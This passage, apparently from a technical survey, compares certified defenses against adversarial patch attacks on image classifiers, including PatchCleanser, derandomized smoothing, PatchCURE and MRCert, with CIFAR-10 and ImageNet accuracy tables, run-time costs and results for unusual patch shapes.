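The percentages above come from labelled test images and do not show whether a particular received image is protected. To show that, a defender has to prove that the received image gets the same label as its unknown clean original. Derandomized smoothing can prove this from its vote margin. Suppose 25 of 32 column views of a received CIFAR-10 image vote for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and a 5×5 patch can touch 8 columns. A patch could have changed at most 8 votes, so "cat" won on the clean original by at least 17 to 15. The label may still be wrong, because the network can mistake a dog for a cat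 by the same margin.

Agreement across all pairs of masks provides the same link. PatchCleanser's proof requires every pair to give the same label, but that label doesn't have to be correct. If every pair of masks on the received image gives "cat", PatchCleanser also returns "cat" for every image that differs from it by one patch, including the clean original.

However, an effective attack on a certified image prevents this agreement, because the model still predicts the original label when a mask hides the patch. PatchCleanser returns the right label for the attacked image but gives the user no proof that the label is right.

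An image that raises no alert in a one-mask detector comes with an even weaker guarantee. Its predicted label is guaranteed to be right only if the clean original would have passed certification, and the user doesn't have the clean original to check.

MRCert aims to give the user a proof for attacked images as well. The difficulty is that a certificate for a received image must cover every image one patch away from it. If the received image already contains a patch, some of those images differ from the clean original by two patches. MRCert therefore uses up to four masks at once:

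1. Apply every pair of masks. If all the labels match the label of the unmasked image, return that label. Issue a certificate if the labels also match under every combination of three masks.
2. Otherwise, look for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two masks are added, and return that label. Issue a certificate if there is a mask whose label also survives any three added masks.
3. If no single mask passes, try the same kind of test starting from pairs of masks, and if that fails too, return the label of the unmasked image. Issue no certificate in either case.

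Step 1 is meant for images that are clean or contain a harmless patch, and step 2 for images where a patch has changed the label. Zhou and colleagues also define a *round-trip* certificate for clean test images. This certificate guarantees that the image and all its patched versions would receive certificates, and it requires the right label under every combination of four masks.

The next table gives their ImageNet results. PatchCURE is a masking defense based on PatchCleanser, and the voting defense is the one from CrossCert.

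| Defense and patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, clean images | Round-trip certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert, 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| Voting, 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE, 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert, 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
| Voting, 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE, 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |

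MRCert keeps the high clean accuracy of masking defenses and does slightly better than voting in round-trip certification. But at the standard patch width of 32 pixels, it guarantees a certificate under every attack for fewer than one in six images.

It does better against a particular attack than in this worst case. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches and looked at those whose label the patch had changed. MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 24.8% of them, and PatchCURE for none. Across all the patched images, PatchCURE returned the right label more often than MRCert (62.2% versus 49.0%), so in this test it would be the better choice for a user who only needs the right label.

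These results count only certificates for correct labels, which the researchers could check because they knew the true classes. In use, a certificate for a wrong label looks the same as one for a correct label. An attacker could exploit this by choosing an image that the model already misclassifies and adding a patch that leaves the wrong label in place. Zhou and colleagues consider this a particular weakness of voting defenses, which mislabel more clean images.

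## What do the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results show?

In 2020, the best recovery defense certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image. PatchCleanser raised this to 62.1% in 2021, and no defense with a complete proof has gone much higher since. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, the best figure rose from 57.7% to 89.1% in the same period and then to about 92% in 2023.

The next two tables contain only recovery results. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Smoothed ViT is the common name for Salman and colleagues' derandomized smoothing with a vision transformer. Greedy Cutout is PatchCleanser with a network trained on especially damaging masks. CertMask is marked "unproven" because its theorems do not show that it returns the right label under attack.

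**CIFAR-10**

| Year | Defense | Network | 0.4% patch (2×2) | 2.4% patch (5×5) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Interval bound propagation | Small CNN | 65.8 / 51.9 | 47.8 / 30.8 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2020 | Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 84.2 / 44.2 | 84.2 / 9.3 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2020 | Derandomized smoothing | ResNet | 83.9 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 56.2 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2020 | PatchGuard | BagNet | 84.5 / 63.8 | 83.9 / 47.3 | Xiang and colleagues |
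| 2020 | PatchGuard, column views | ResNet | 84.7 / 69.2 | 84.6 / 57.7 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2021 | BagCert | Similar to BagNet | 86.0 / 72.9 | 86.0 / 60.0 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2021 | Smoothed ViT | ViT-B | 90.8 / 78.1 | 90.8 / 67.6 (labelled 4×4) | Salman and colleagues |
| 2021 | PatchCleanser | ResNet | 98.0 / 88.5 | 97.8 / 78.8 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2021 | PatchCleanser | ViT-B | 99.0 / 94.3 | 98.7 / 89.1 | Xiang and colleagues |
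| 2023 | Greedy Cutout | ViT-B | 99.0 / 95.3 | 98.8 / 92.0 | Saha and colleagues |
| 2023 | PatchCURE | ViT-B | – | 96.8 / 70.3 (2% patch) | *PatchCURE* |
| 2025 | CertMask (unproven) | ViT-B | 99.0 / 97.7 | 98.8 / 96.4 | Lyu and colleagues |

**ImageNet**

| Year | Defense | Network | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Clipped BagNet | BagNet | 49.5 / 13.4 | 49.5 / 7.1 | 49.5 / 3.1 | Xiang and colleagues |
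| 2020 | Derandomized smoothing | ResNet-50 | 44.4 / 17.7 | 44.4 / 14.0 | 44.4 / 11.2 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2020 | PatchGuard | BagNet | 55.1 / 32.3 | 54.6 / 26.0 | 54.1 / 19.7 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2020 | PatchGuard, column views | ResNet-50 | 44.1 / 19.7 | 43.6 / 15.7 | 43.0 / 12.5 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2021 | BagCert | Similar to BagNet | 45.3 / 27.8 | 45.3 / 22.7 | 45.3 / 18.0 | Xiang and colleagues |
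| 2021 | Smoothed ViT | ViT-B | 69.3 / 43.8 | 69.3 / 38.3 | 69.3 / 34.3 | Salman and colleagues |
| 2021 | PatchCleanser | ResNet | 81.7 / 58.4 | 81.6 / 53.0 | 81.4 / 50.0 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2021 | PatchCleanser | ViT-B | 84.1 / 66.4 | 83.9 / 62.1 | 83.8 / 59.0 | Xiang and colleagues |
| 2022 | ECViT | ViT | – | 78.6 / 41.7 | – | *PatchCURE* |
| 2022 | ViP | ViT | – | 75.8 / 40.4 | – | *PatchCURE* |
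| 2023 | Greedy Cutout | ViT-B | 82.0 / 65.6 | 82.0 / 63.1 | 82.0 / 62.3 | Saha and colleagues |
| 2023 | PatchCURE, most robust version | ViT-B | – | 82.5 / 61.6 | – | *PatchCURE* |
| 2025 | CertMask (unproven) | ViT-B | 84.1 / 77.6 | 84.5 / 75.5 | 84.5 / 74.0 | Lyu and colleagues |

With a 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchCleanser's ViT has a higher certified accuracy than the clean accuracy of BagCert or any 2020 defense. It certifies about three-quarters of the images it classifies correctly, compared with just over half for Smoothed ViT and about a third for the original derandomized smoothing.

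The ranking of the older defenses depends on the dataset. BagCert does much better than PatchGuard with BagNet on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet. Interval bound propagation (IBP) has no ImageNet results. On CIFAR-10, it certifies more images than Clipped BagNet at both patch sizes, but its clean accuracy is far lower.

### Why the rows are not strictly comparable

#### Pretraining

PatchCleanser's ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, before its training on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. *PatchCURE* reports 82.5% clean and 61.1% certified accuracy for the same defense with a ViT trained only on the standard ImageNet images, so the extra data seem to add about one percentage point. The effect is probably larger on CIFAR-10, where an undefended ViT that starts from ImageNet weights classifies 99.0% of images correctly. IBP's small network, built for 32×32 images,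 presumably had no such pretraining.

#### Enlarged images

PatchCleanser, Greedy Cutout, PatchCURE and CertMask enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels to suit their networks. A 5×5 patch then becomes 35 pixels wide. PatchCURE's CIFAR-10 result is for a 32-pixel patch on the enlarged image, or about 4.6 original pixels, so its task is slightly easier than the standard one.

When a defense enlarges the image, it also matters whether the attacker adds the patch before or after enlargement. Bicubic interpolation, which Xiang and colleagues use, computes each new pixel from a 4×4 block of old ones. A 5×5 patch on the original image can therefore affect a square up to 56 pixels wide on the enlarged one, though only faintly at the edges. A certificate for a 35-pixel patch does not cover that whole square. The published CIFAR-10 certificates for these defenses seem to assume that the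 attacker adds the patch after enlargement, and *PatchCURE* states this. Defenses that classify the 32×32 image directly do not have this problem.

#### Settings and mask budgets

Several defenses have more than one published score because their settings trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy. *PatchCURE* lists ViP at 75.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet, while *MRCert* lists it at 70.8% and 41.4%. Smoothed ViT's clean accuracy also depends on the column width.

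PatchCURE is a family of defenses that mask either the image or the network's features. Its versions certify between 34.9% and 61.6% of ImageNet images. The version that Zhou and colleagues ran for MRCert certified 53.4%, about eight percentage points below the best.

The number of masks also matters. When Saha and colleagues ran PatchCleanser's ViT with 9 masks instead of 36, certified accuracy fell from 61.2% to 55.2% on ImageNet and from 87.9% to 83.5% on CIFAR-10. The six-point drop on ImageNet is about three times the gain from their own training method with 36 masks.

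#### Test subsets and repeated runs

Xiang and colleagues used only 500 test images for their experiments with several patches and other patch shapes. On that sample, PatchCleanser certified 68.2% of ImageNet images against a 1% square patch, compared with 66.4% in the main results. With 500 images, the standard error is about two percentage points, so this gap can easily be due to chance.

Scores also change when another team runs a defense or lists its results. The first three later figures in the next table are from Xiang and colleagues' comparison, and the rest are from Saha and colleagues' runs of PatchCleanser.

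| Defense and test | Original certified accuracy | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 30.3% | 30.8% |
| Derandomized smoothing, CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 57.6% | 56.2% |
| BagCert, ImageNet, 2% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| PatchCleanser with ViT, ImageNet, 2% | 62.1% | 61.2% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet, ImageNet, 2% | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| PatchCleanser with ViT, CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 89.1% | 87.9% |
| PatchCleanser with ResNet, CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 88.5% | 86.1% |

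Xiang and colleagues obtained their BagCert numbers from its developers through private communication because no source code was available. These numbers closely match the published results but do not independently confirm them.

The differences in this table reach 2.4 points, so a gap of one or two points between results from different papers is weak evidence that one defense is better. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable if the networks, images and masks stay the same.

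### The highest published figures

CertMask has the highest published figures claimed for recovery. The tables show its main configuration, with differently placed masks. When the masks repeat the same positions, Lyu and colleagues report higher certified accuracy of 78.6% on ImageNet with 3% patches and 97.8% on CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches.

These figures should not count as recovery records, since CertMask has no complete recovery proof and its scores resemble those of detection defenses.

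The CertMask paper also contains details that are hard to reconcile:

- Certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from 76% with 40-pixel masks to 62% with 120-pixel masks. Yet the paper also reports about 66.8% as patches grow to 130 pixels, and only masks at least that wide could hide them.
- The main text describes networks pretrained on ImageNet. An appendix says that the networks for the other datasets were trained from scratch for ten passes, which would be very unlikely to give a ViT its reported clean accuracy of 98.8% on CIFAR-10.
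- The paper lists Greedy Cutout at 82.4% clean and 64.9% certified accuracy, while Saha and colleagues report 82.0% and 63.1%.

No one appears to have independently rerun CertMask as of October 2026. In MRCert, published that month, Zhou and colleagues still describe PatchCURE as the state of the art among masking defenses and do not discuss CertMask.

Among defenses with a complete recovery proof, Greedy Cutout has the highest scores. The ViT version in the tables leads for every patch size except 1% on ImageNet, where the ConvNeXt version leads with 66.5%. On CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches, two variants of the training method reach 92.2%, compared with 92.0% in the table.

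The best ImageNet figure may be slightly higher than the main results suggest. In an appendix, Saha and colleagues list another training variant that certifies 63.8% of images against 3% patches. A certificate for a 3% square also covers a 2% square, so this network certifies at least 63.8% against 2% patches too. However, they note alongside the results that they lacked the resources for this kind of training on ImageNet. They probably meant the exhaustive mask search, whose ImageNet entries are blank, but this is uncertain.

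Greedy Cutout does not seem to have been reproduced by another team either. Saha and colleagues ran PatchCleanser independently and came within about a percentage point of its ViT results for the larger standard patches. *PatchCURE*'s 61.1% on ImageNet is a further but less independent check, because Xiang and Mittal worked on both defenses. The highest reproduced recovery figures are therefore about 61–62% on ImageNet with 2% patches and 88–89% on CIFAR-10 with 5×5 patches.

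### How much came from the method and how much from the network

PatchCleanser arrived at about the same time as vision transformers, so the rise in accuracy in the tables combines the effects of both. Results for derandomized smoothing offer the best way to separate these effects, because Salman and colleagues changed only its base classifier.

The next table goes from the original derandomized smoothing to PatchCleanser in small steps, for 2% patches on ImageNet.

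| Defense and network | Certified accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50, original result | 14.0% | – |
| Smoothing, ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues' training | 18.3% | 4.3 |
| Smoothing, Wide ResNet-101-2 | 28.1% | 9.8 |
| Smoothing, ViT-B | 38.3% | 10.2 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B, standard ImageNet data only | 61.1% | 22.8 |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B, with ImageNet-21k | 62.1% | 1.0 |

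Changing the method accounts for just under half of the total rise of 48.1 points, and changing the network accounts for 20 points, or about 42%. About half of the network's contribution comes from using a larger ResNet, and the other half from replacing that ResNet with a transformer of similar size. Better training and extra data account for the remaining 11%.

However, the shares depend on the order of the steps, because on ImageNet a better network helps smoothing more than it helps PatchCleanser. The next table compares both methods with both kinds of network.

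| Dataset and network | Smoothing | PatchCleanser | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet | 18.3% | 53.0% | 34.7 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 38.3% | 62.1% | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 59.0% | 78.8% | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 67.6% | 89.1% | 21.5 |

On ImageNet, changing the method first accounts for 34.7 of the 48.1 points gained, or 72%, and the transformer adds only 9.1. The method's share of the gain is therefore between about half and 72%, depending on the order of the changes.

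The upper figure of 34.7 points is probably too high because some of it must come from PatchCleanser's better starting network. PatchCleanser's ResNet classifies 82.3% of ImageNet images correctly without a defense, compared with 76.1% for the ResNet-50 in the smoothing experiment.

On CIFAR-10, the order matters less. Certified accuracy rose by 32.9 points, from 56.2% in the main table to PatchCleanser's 89.1%. The method accounts for 60–65% of this gain and the network for 26–31%. If Salman and colleagues tested 4×4 patches, as labeled, smoothing would score lower on 5×5 patches and the method's share would be larger. But pretraining and image enlargement may account for some of the gain attributed to the method.

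#### Closer comparisons of the method

ViP and the version of PatchCleanser tested in *PatchCURE* both start from masked autoencoders, so their networks are more alike than those of Smoothed ViT and PatchCleanser. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser still leads by about 21 points, certifying 61.1% to ViP's 40.4%.

One version of PatchCURE helps explain this gap. It uses the same kind of pretraining, but each feature depends only on a vertical strip of the image 16 pixels wide. Like ViP, it combines evidence from narrow views, but it uses double masking on the features instead of a vote, and it certifies 47.1%. This suggests that about 7 of the 21 points come from replacing the vote with double masking, and the other 14 from letting the network use nearly the whole image. These shares are only approximate because the defenses also differ in their training.

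The closest match is in MRCert, where Zhou and colleagues ran a voting defense and a version of PatchCURE with the same type of vision transformer as the base model. Against 32-pixel patches, they obtained these results:

| Dataset | Voting: clean / certified | PatchCURE: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 71.4% / 41.2% | 81.4% / 53.4% |
| ImageNette | 96.2% / 87.6% | 99.4% / 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% / 68.6% | 98.2% / 80.9% |

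Masking does better on every measure, and its certified accuracy is about 12 points higher on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The gain is smaller than in the earlier comparisons, at least partly because the version of PatchCURE tested was not the most robust one. In their 2025 paper on classifiers that return several labels, Zhou and colleagues also conclude that masking defenses outperform voting defenses when only the top label counts.

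#### Closer comparisons of the network

*PatchCURE* also reports ImageNet results for two models with almost the same method and receptive field size. With BagNet-33, whose features each see 33×33 pixels, the defense reaches 70.8% clean and 42.2% certified accuracy. With a transformer whose features see 32×32 pixels, it reaches 71.3% and 46.8%. The transformer's certified accuracy is only 4.6 points higher, and some of that difference may come from its pretraining, since the researchers trained BagNet from scratch.

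Training can matter more than this difference in architecture. PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet images with BagNet-17 in 2020, and PatchCURE certified 44.1% with the same architecture in 2023. Between the two papers, BagNet-17's clean accuracy without a defense rose from 56.5% to 67.3%, mainly because of a newer training recipe. PatchCURE also replaced robust masking with double masking, so the 18-point gain in certified accuracy reflects changes in both training and masking.

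#### What the data cannot separate

No experiment tests every method with the same network, weights and training. PatchCleanser's networks are trained on images with missing squares, while a smoothing defense's base classifier is trained on narrow strips of images. Each kind of training suits one defense's proof, so giving both defenses identical weights would not be a fair test either.

Some defenses restrict which networks can be used. IBP's 30% on CIFAR-10 is due to both its loose bounds and the small network that those bounds require. PatchGuard and BagCert need small receptive fields, so they cannot use an ordinary ViT. Their low clean accuracy on ImageNet is partly due to the method, but PatchCURE's results with BagNet-17 suggest that training in 2020 exaggerated the method's effect.

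## What does each defense cost, and what happens when the patch is not one known square?

PatchCleanser has the highest reproduced certified accuracy, but it classifies every image dozens of times. Xiang and colleagues timed it against earlier defenses on ImageNet, processing one image at a time on one RTX 2080 Ti GPU. The measurements date from 2021, so the relative run times matter more than the absolute ones.

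| Defense | Passes through the network | Time per image | Certified accuracy, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 1 | 12.0 ms | 7.1% |
| BagCert | 1 | about 14.0 ms | 22.7% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet | 1 | 44.2 ms | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT, 4 masks | 4 or more | 78.8 ms | 44.3% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT, 36 masks | 36 or more | 672.4 ms | 62.2% |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet | One per column | 4,740 ms | 14.0% |
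| PatchGuard, column views | One per column | 4,918 ms | 15.7% |

### Where the time goes

An undefended ViT took 16.7 ms per image on the same machine. PatchCleanser with 36 masks took about 40 times as long, which is consistent with 36 first-round predictions and an occasional second round. Derandomized smoothing needs more than 200 forward passes because it classifies a separate view for every column of the image.

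PatchGuard with BagNet needs only one pass, but it took over three times as long as Clipped BagNet, presumably because it had to find the strongest window for each of the 1,000 classes. Better code can avoid most of that extra time. *PatchCURE* later reported 11.5 ms for PatchGuard and 11.6 ms for both Clipped BagNet and BagCert, measured on a different GPU. Interval bound propagation (IBP) has no ImageNet results, but it also needs only one pass.

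An attacker can make PatchCleanser much slower than these averages. Clean images rarely need a second round, but an attacker can cause one by making the first-round labels disagree. In the worst case, the defense classifies all 666 masked images, which would take about 11 seconds at 16.7 ms each. The certificate guarantees the label but does not cover running time. Challenger masking, the faster version of the second round, never needs more than 71 predictions, or about 1.2 seconds.

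Xiang and colleagues suggest running the masked predictions in parallel on several GPUs or defending only some of the frames in a video. They also point out that PatchCleanser can use spare computing time to certify more images by adding masks, which PatchGuard and BagCert cannot do.

The ranking may be different on CIFAR-10, because PatchCleanser enlarges the images and smoothing needs just 32 passes.

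### Cheaper smoothing

Salman and colleagues made smoothing much faster by dropping the tokens for blank parts of each view. For a batch of 1,024 ImageNet images, smoothing took 149.5 seconds with a ResNet-50 and 31.5 seconds with the larger ViT-B. An undefended ViT-B took 0.95 seconds, so smoothing multiplied its run time by about 33, compared with 40 for PatchCleanser.

They then used only every tenth column, which cut the time to 3.2 seconds. A patch still touches about the same share of the views, so the vote works as before. Clean accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.3%, and certified accuracy against 2% patches fell from 38.3% to 36.9%. Certified accuracy against 1% patches fell more, from 43.8% to 36.9%. The two patch sizes now have the same score, presumably because both touch the same number of the remaining columns.

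Such ratios depend heavily on the set-up. With columns 37 pixels wide, the smoothed ViT-B takes 62 times as long as the undefended network, based on Salman and colleagues' times. *PatchCURE* reports 0.8 images per second for what appears to be the same setting and 191.7 for the undefended network, a factor of about 240.

### Training time

IBP takes little compute to run but a lot to train. Levine and Feizi compared its training time with that of their own method, derandomized smoothing, on the same model of GPU. For CIFAR-10, the best IBP network took 15.4 GPU hours and the derandomized smoothing network took 2.5. For MNIST, the figures were 8.4 hours and 1.0.

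PatchCleanser needs no training of its own, and the optional Cutout step adds little to the cost of fine-tuning.

### PatchCURE: masking halfway through the network

PatchGuard needs only one pass through the network because it masks features at the end, while PatchCleanser needs many because it masks the input image. PatchCURE (released in 2023, published at a conference in 2024) lets the defender place the masks anywhere in between.

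The layers before the masks run once per image and have small receptive fields, so a patch can corrupt only a limited window of their features. The defense then applies double masking to these features and runs the remaining layers, which may combine information from the whole image, on every masked copy. To certify an image, the defender uses PatchGuard's formula to compute the maximum size of the corrupted window, then checks two-mask correctness on the features instead of the pixels.

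The main version of PatchCURE starts from a ViT-B with 12 attention layers and a grid of 14×14 tokens, each covering 16×16 pixels. In the layers before the masks, tokens exchange information only within vertical strips one or two tokens wide, or within squares of 2×2 tokens. If the masks come after layer 12, the defense repeats only the final averaging and classification, which take almost no computation. If they come before the first layer, PatchCURE becomes a form of PatchCleanser.

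The next table shows ImageNet results for 2% patches. All the networks trained on the standard ImageNet images only.

| Token groups | Layers before the masks | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ViT-B | – | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Wide strips | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Wide strips | 11 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| Wide strips | 9 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
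| Wide strips | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| Wide strips | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Narrow strips | 12 | 76.3% | 47.1% | 182.0 |
| Narrow strips | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| Squares | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Squares | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 0 | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 0 | 82.0% | 55.1% | 12.5 |

The fastest version runs almost as quickly as the undefended network and still certifies 44.2% of images. Its main drawback is a 5.4-point drop in clean accuracy, but moving the masks to the middle of the network recovers most of that.

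From the fastest setting to the slowest, moving the masks raises certified accuracy by only 3.6 points with wide strips but by almost 15 with squares, probably because of the masks' shapes. A 32×32 patch can touch two neighbouring wide strips, so a mask has to cover 4 of the 14 token columns, and a pair of masks can hide 57% of the image. With squares, the patch reaches at most 16 of the 196 tokens, and a pair of masks hides at most 16% of the image.

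*PatchCURE* claims the best robustness at every level of efficiency. This holds only if PatchCleanser counts as part of the PatchCURE family, because PatchCleanser's fastest setting certifies more images and runs faster than the narrow strips with early masks.

#### Double masking against robust masking

The paper also tests PatchGuard's robust masking on the same networks. With narrow strips, robust masking certifies 29.9% of images at 188.7 images per second, compared with 47.1% at 182.0 for double masking. With the newly trained BagNet-17, robust masking certifies 27.6%, barely more than the 26.0% that PatchGuard reached in 2020. Most of PatchCURE's gain with that architecture therefore seems to come from the masking rule rather than the newer training.

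The two certification conditions suggest why. In PatchGuard's worst case, the correct class loses two windows of evidence, while the rival class loses only the window under the patch. Under double masking, both classes lose the same two windows. If the evidence for each class is never negative and is summed, every image that passes PatchGuard's condition also passes double masking's, but an image can pass double masking's and fail PatchGuard's.

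A defender who only needs to detect attacks can apply a single round of masks to the same features. With wide strips, this certifies detection on 64.7% of ImageNet images at 196.8 images per second. Minority Reports with a full ViT certifies 74.3%, but at 2.5 images per second.

### When the patch size is unknown

All these results assume the defender knows the patch size or an upper limit on it. Derandomized smoothing, Clipped BagNet and BagCert can label images without this limit but need it to certify the labels.

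PatchGuard and PatchCleanser use a mask size chosen in advance for a given patch size, and their proofs fail for larger patches. With PatchCleanser's default masks for 32×32 patches, a 33×33 patch that starts at column 32 extends one pixel past the first mask and begins one pixel before the second, so neither hides it completely. Only 4 of the 192 possible starting columns have this problem, but the attacker can choose one of them.

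A cautious defender can assume a larger patch than expected. PatchCleanser's certificate depends on the masks alone, so a defense built for 64×64 patches certifies the same images against 32×32 patches. Xiang and colleagues found that this defense certifies 46.1% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.1% for one built for the smaller size. Overestimating the patch area by a factor of four therefore lowers certified accuracy by 16 points. Clean accuracy hardly changes, and the defense still uses 36 masks.

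### Large patches

The same experiment shows the limits of PatchCleanser with 36 masks. The mask widths in this table, and the share of the image each mask hides, follow from PatchCleanser's formulas.

| Patch | Share of the image | Mask width | Most that a pair of masks hides | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2% | 64 | 16% | 62.1% |
| 64×64 | 8% | 90 | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 25% | 130 | 65% | 20.5% |

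Clean accuracy stays above 80% even with masks for 112×112-pixel patches. It falls to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, when the defender prepares for 192×192 patches.

The certified accuracy of derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet falls to zero by a patch width of 96 pixels. Smoothing cannot certify any image at this width because the patch touches more than half of the 25-pixel columns, so even a unanimous vote is not a large enough lead. For Clipped BagNet, the patch can corrupt 14×14 = 196 of the 676 features, so the correct class needs a lead of more than 392 from the other 480, an average of over 0.8 per feature when the maximum is 2.

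As patches get larger, the fastest version of PatchCURE, which uses wide strips, loses certified accuracy most quickly, and the version with square groups loses it more slowly. PatchCURE's developers therefore recommend the smallest receptive field that still gives acceptable clean accuracy.

### Wide, flat patches

Levine and Feizi state their column certificate for square patches, but it works for a patch of any height, because height doesn't affect how many full-height columns the patch touches. If the patch is b pixels wide and the columns are s pixels wide, the winning label needs a lead of 2(b + s − 1) votes.

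These are the consequences for CIFAR-10 with 32 columns of width 4:

| Patch, height × width | Pixels | Columns touched | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 25 | 8 | 16 |
| 32×5 | 160 | 8 | 16 |
| 1×14 | 14 | 17 | 34, more than the 32 votes available |

A certificate for a 5×5 square therefore also covers a strip five pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom. But no image has a certificate against a horizontal line 14 pixels long, although this line contains fewer pixels than the square. On a 224×224 ImageNet picture with columns 19 pixels wide, a line of 95 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, is enough to rule out a certificate.

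The failed certificate does not mean that such an attack would work. The line changes only one of the 32 pixel rows in each view it touches, and the base classifier may well ignore it. The proof cannot account for this because it assumes that the attacker completely controls every view the line touches.

Voting over rows instead has trouble with tall, thin patches. Square blocks are less sensitive to patch shape. With 12×12 blocks on CIFAR-10, the 14-pixel line touches 12 × 25 = 300 of the 1,024 views, compared with 256 for a 5×5 patch. IBP also works well against lines on CIFAR-10 if the defender computes a new certificate for that shape.

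### Any rectangle of a given area

PatchCleanser can defend against many patch shapes at once if its mask set covers all of them. Xiang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who may use any upright rectangle covering at most 1% of a 224×224 image, or about 502 pixels. That limit allows thousands of shapes, from a 22×22 square to a line across the whole picture.

The defense does not need separate masks for each one. Six larger rectangles are enough to contain them all:

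5×224, 12×83, 23×38, 39×20, 84×12 and 224×5.

A patch at most 5 pixels high fits inside the first rectangle. A patch between 6 and 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide (502 / 6, rounded down), so it fits inside the second, and the same reasoning covers the other heights. The defender builds masks for each of the six rectangles and combines them into one set.

On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 49.8% against any such rectangle and 68.2% against a 1% square. On CIFAR-10, it certified 82.6% and 92.6%, respectively. The larger mask set raised clean accuracy on ImageNet slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%. Xiang and colleagues explain that a wrong label from one mask has to pass more checks in the second round, so it is less likely to survive.

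### More than one patch

To handle two patches, PatchCleanser replaces each mask with a pair of masks, so that at least one pair hides both patches. Certification then requires the classifier to predict the correct label under every combination of four masks.

The defense certified 45.8% of ImageNet images against two 1% squares and 63.2% of the same number of images against one 2% square. The attacker controls about the same number of pixels in both cases, but being able to place them in two locations lowers the certified share by over 17 points. The drop was about 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNette.

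The number of predictions also grows quickly. With 36 basic masks, the first round would need predictions for all 666 single masks and pairs, as many as certifying an image against one patch requires. Certifying an image against two patches would take 66,711 predictions.

Smoothing can handle two patches without modification, but the winning label needs a larger lead. Two patches can touch twice as many columns as one, so with 19-pixel columns on ImageNet, two 32×32 patches can affect 100 of the 224 views. The winning label then needs a lead of 200 votes, for example 212 to 12. PatchCURE is more practical against two patches. Its version with square groups and masks after the last layer certifies 34.9% of ImageNet images against two 32×32 patches, down from 46.8% against one, and still processes 164.6 images per second.
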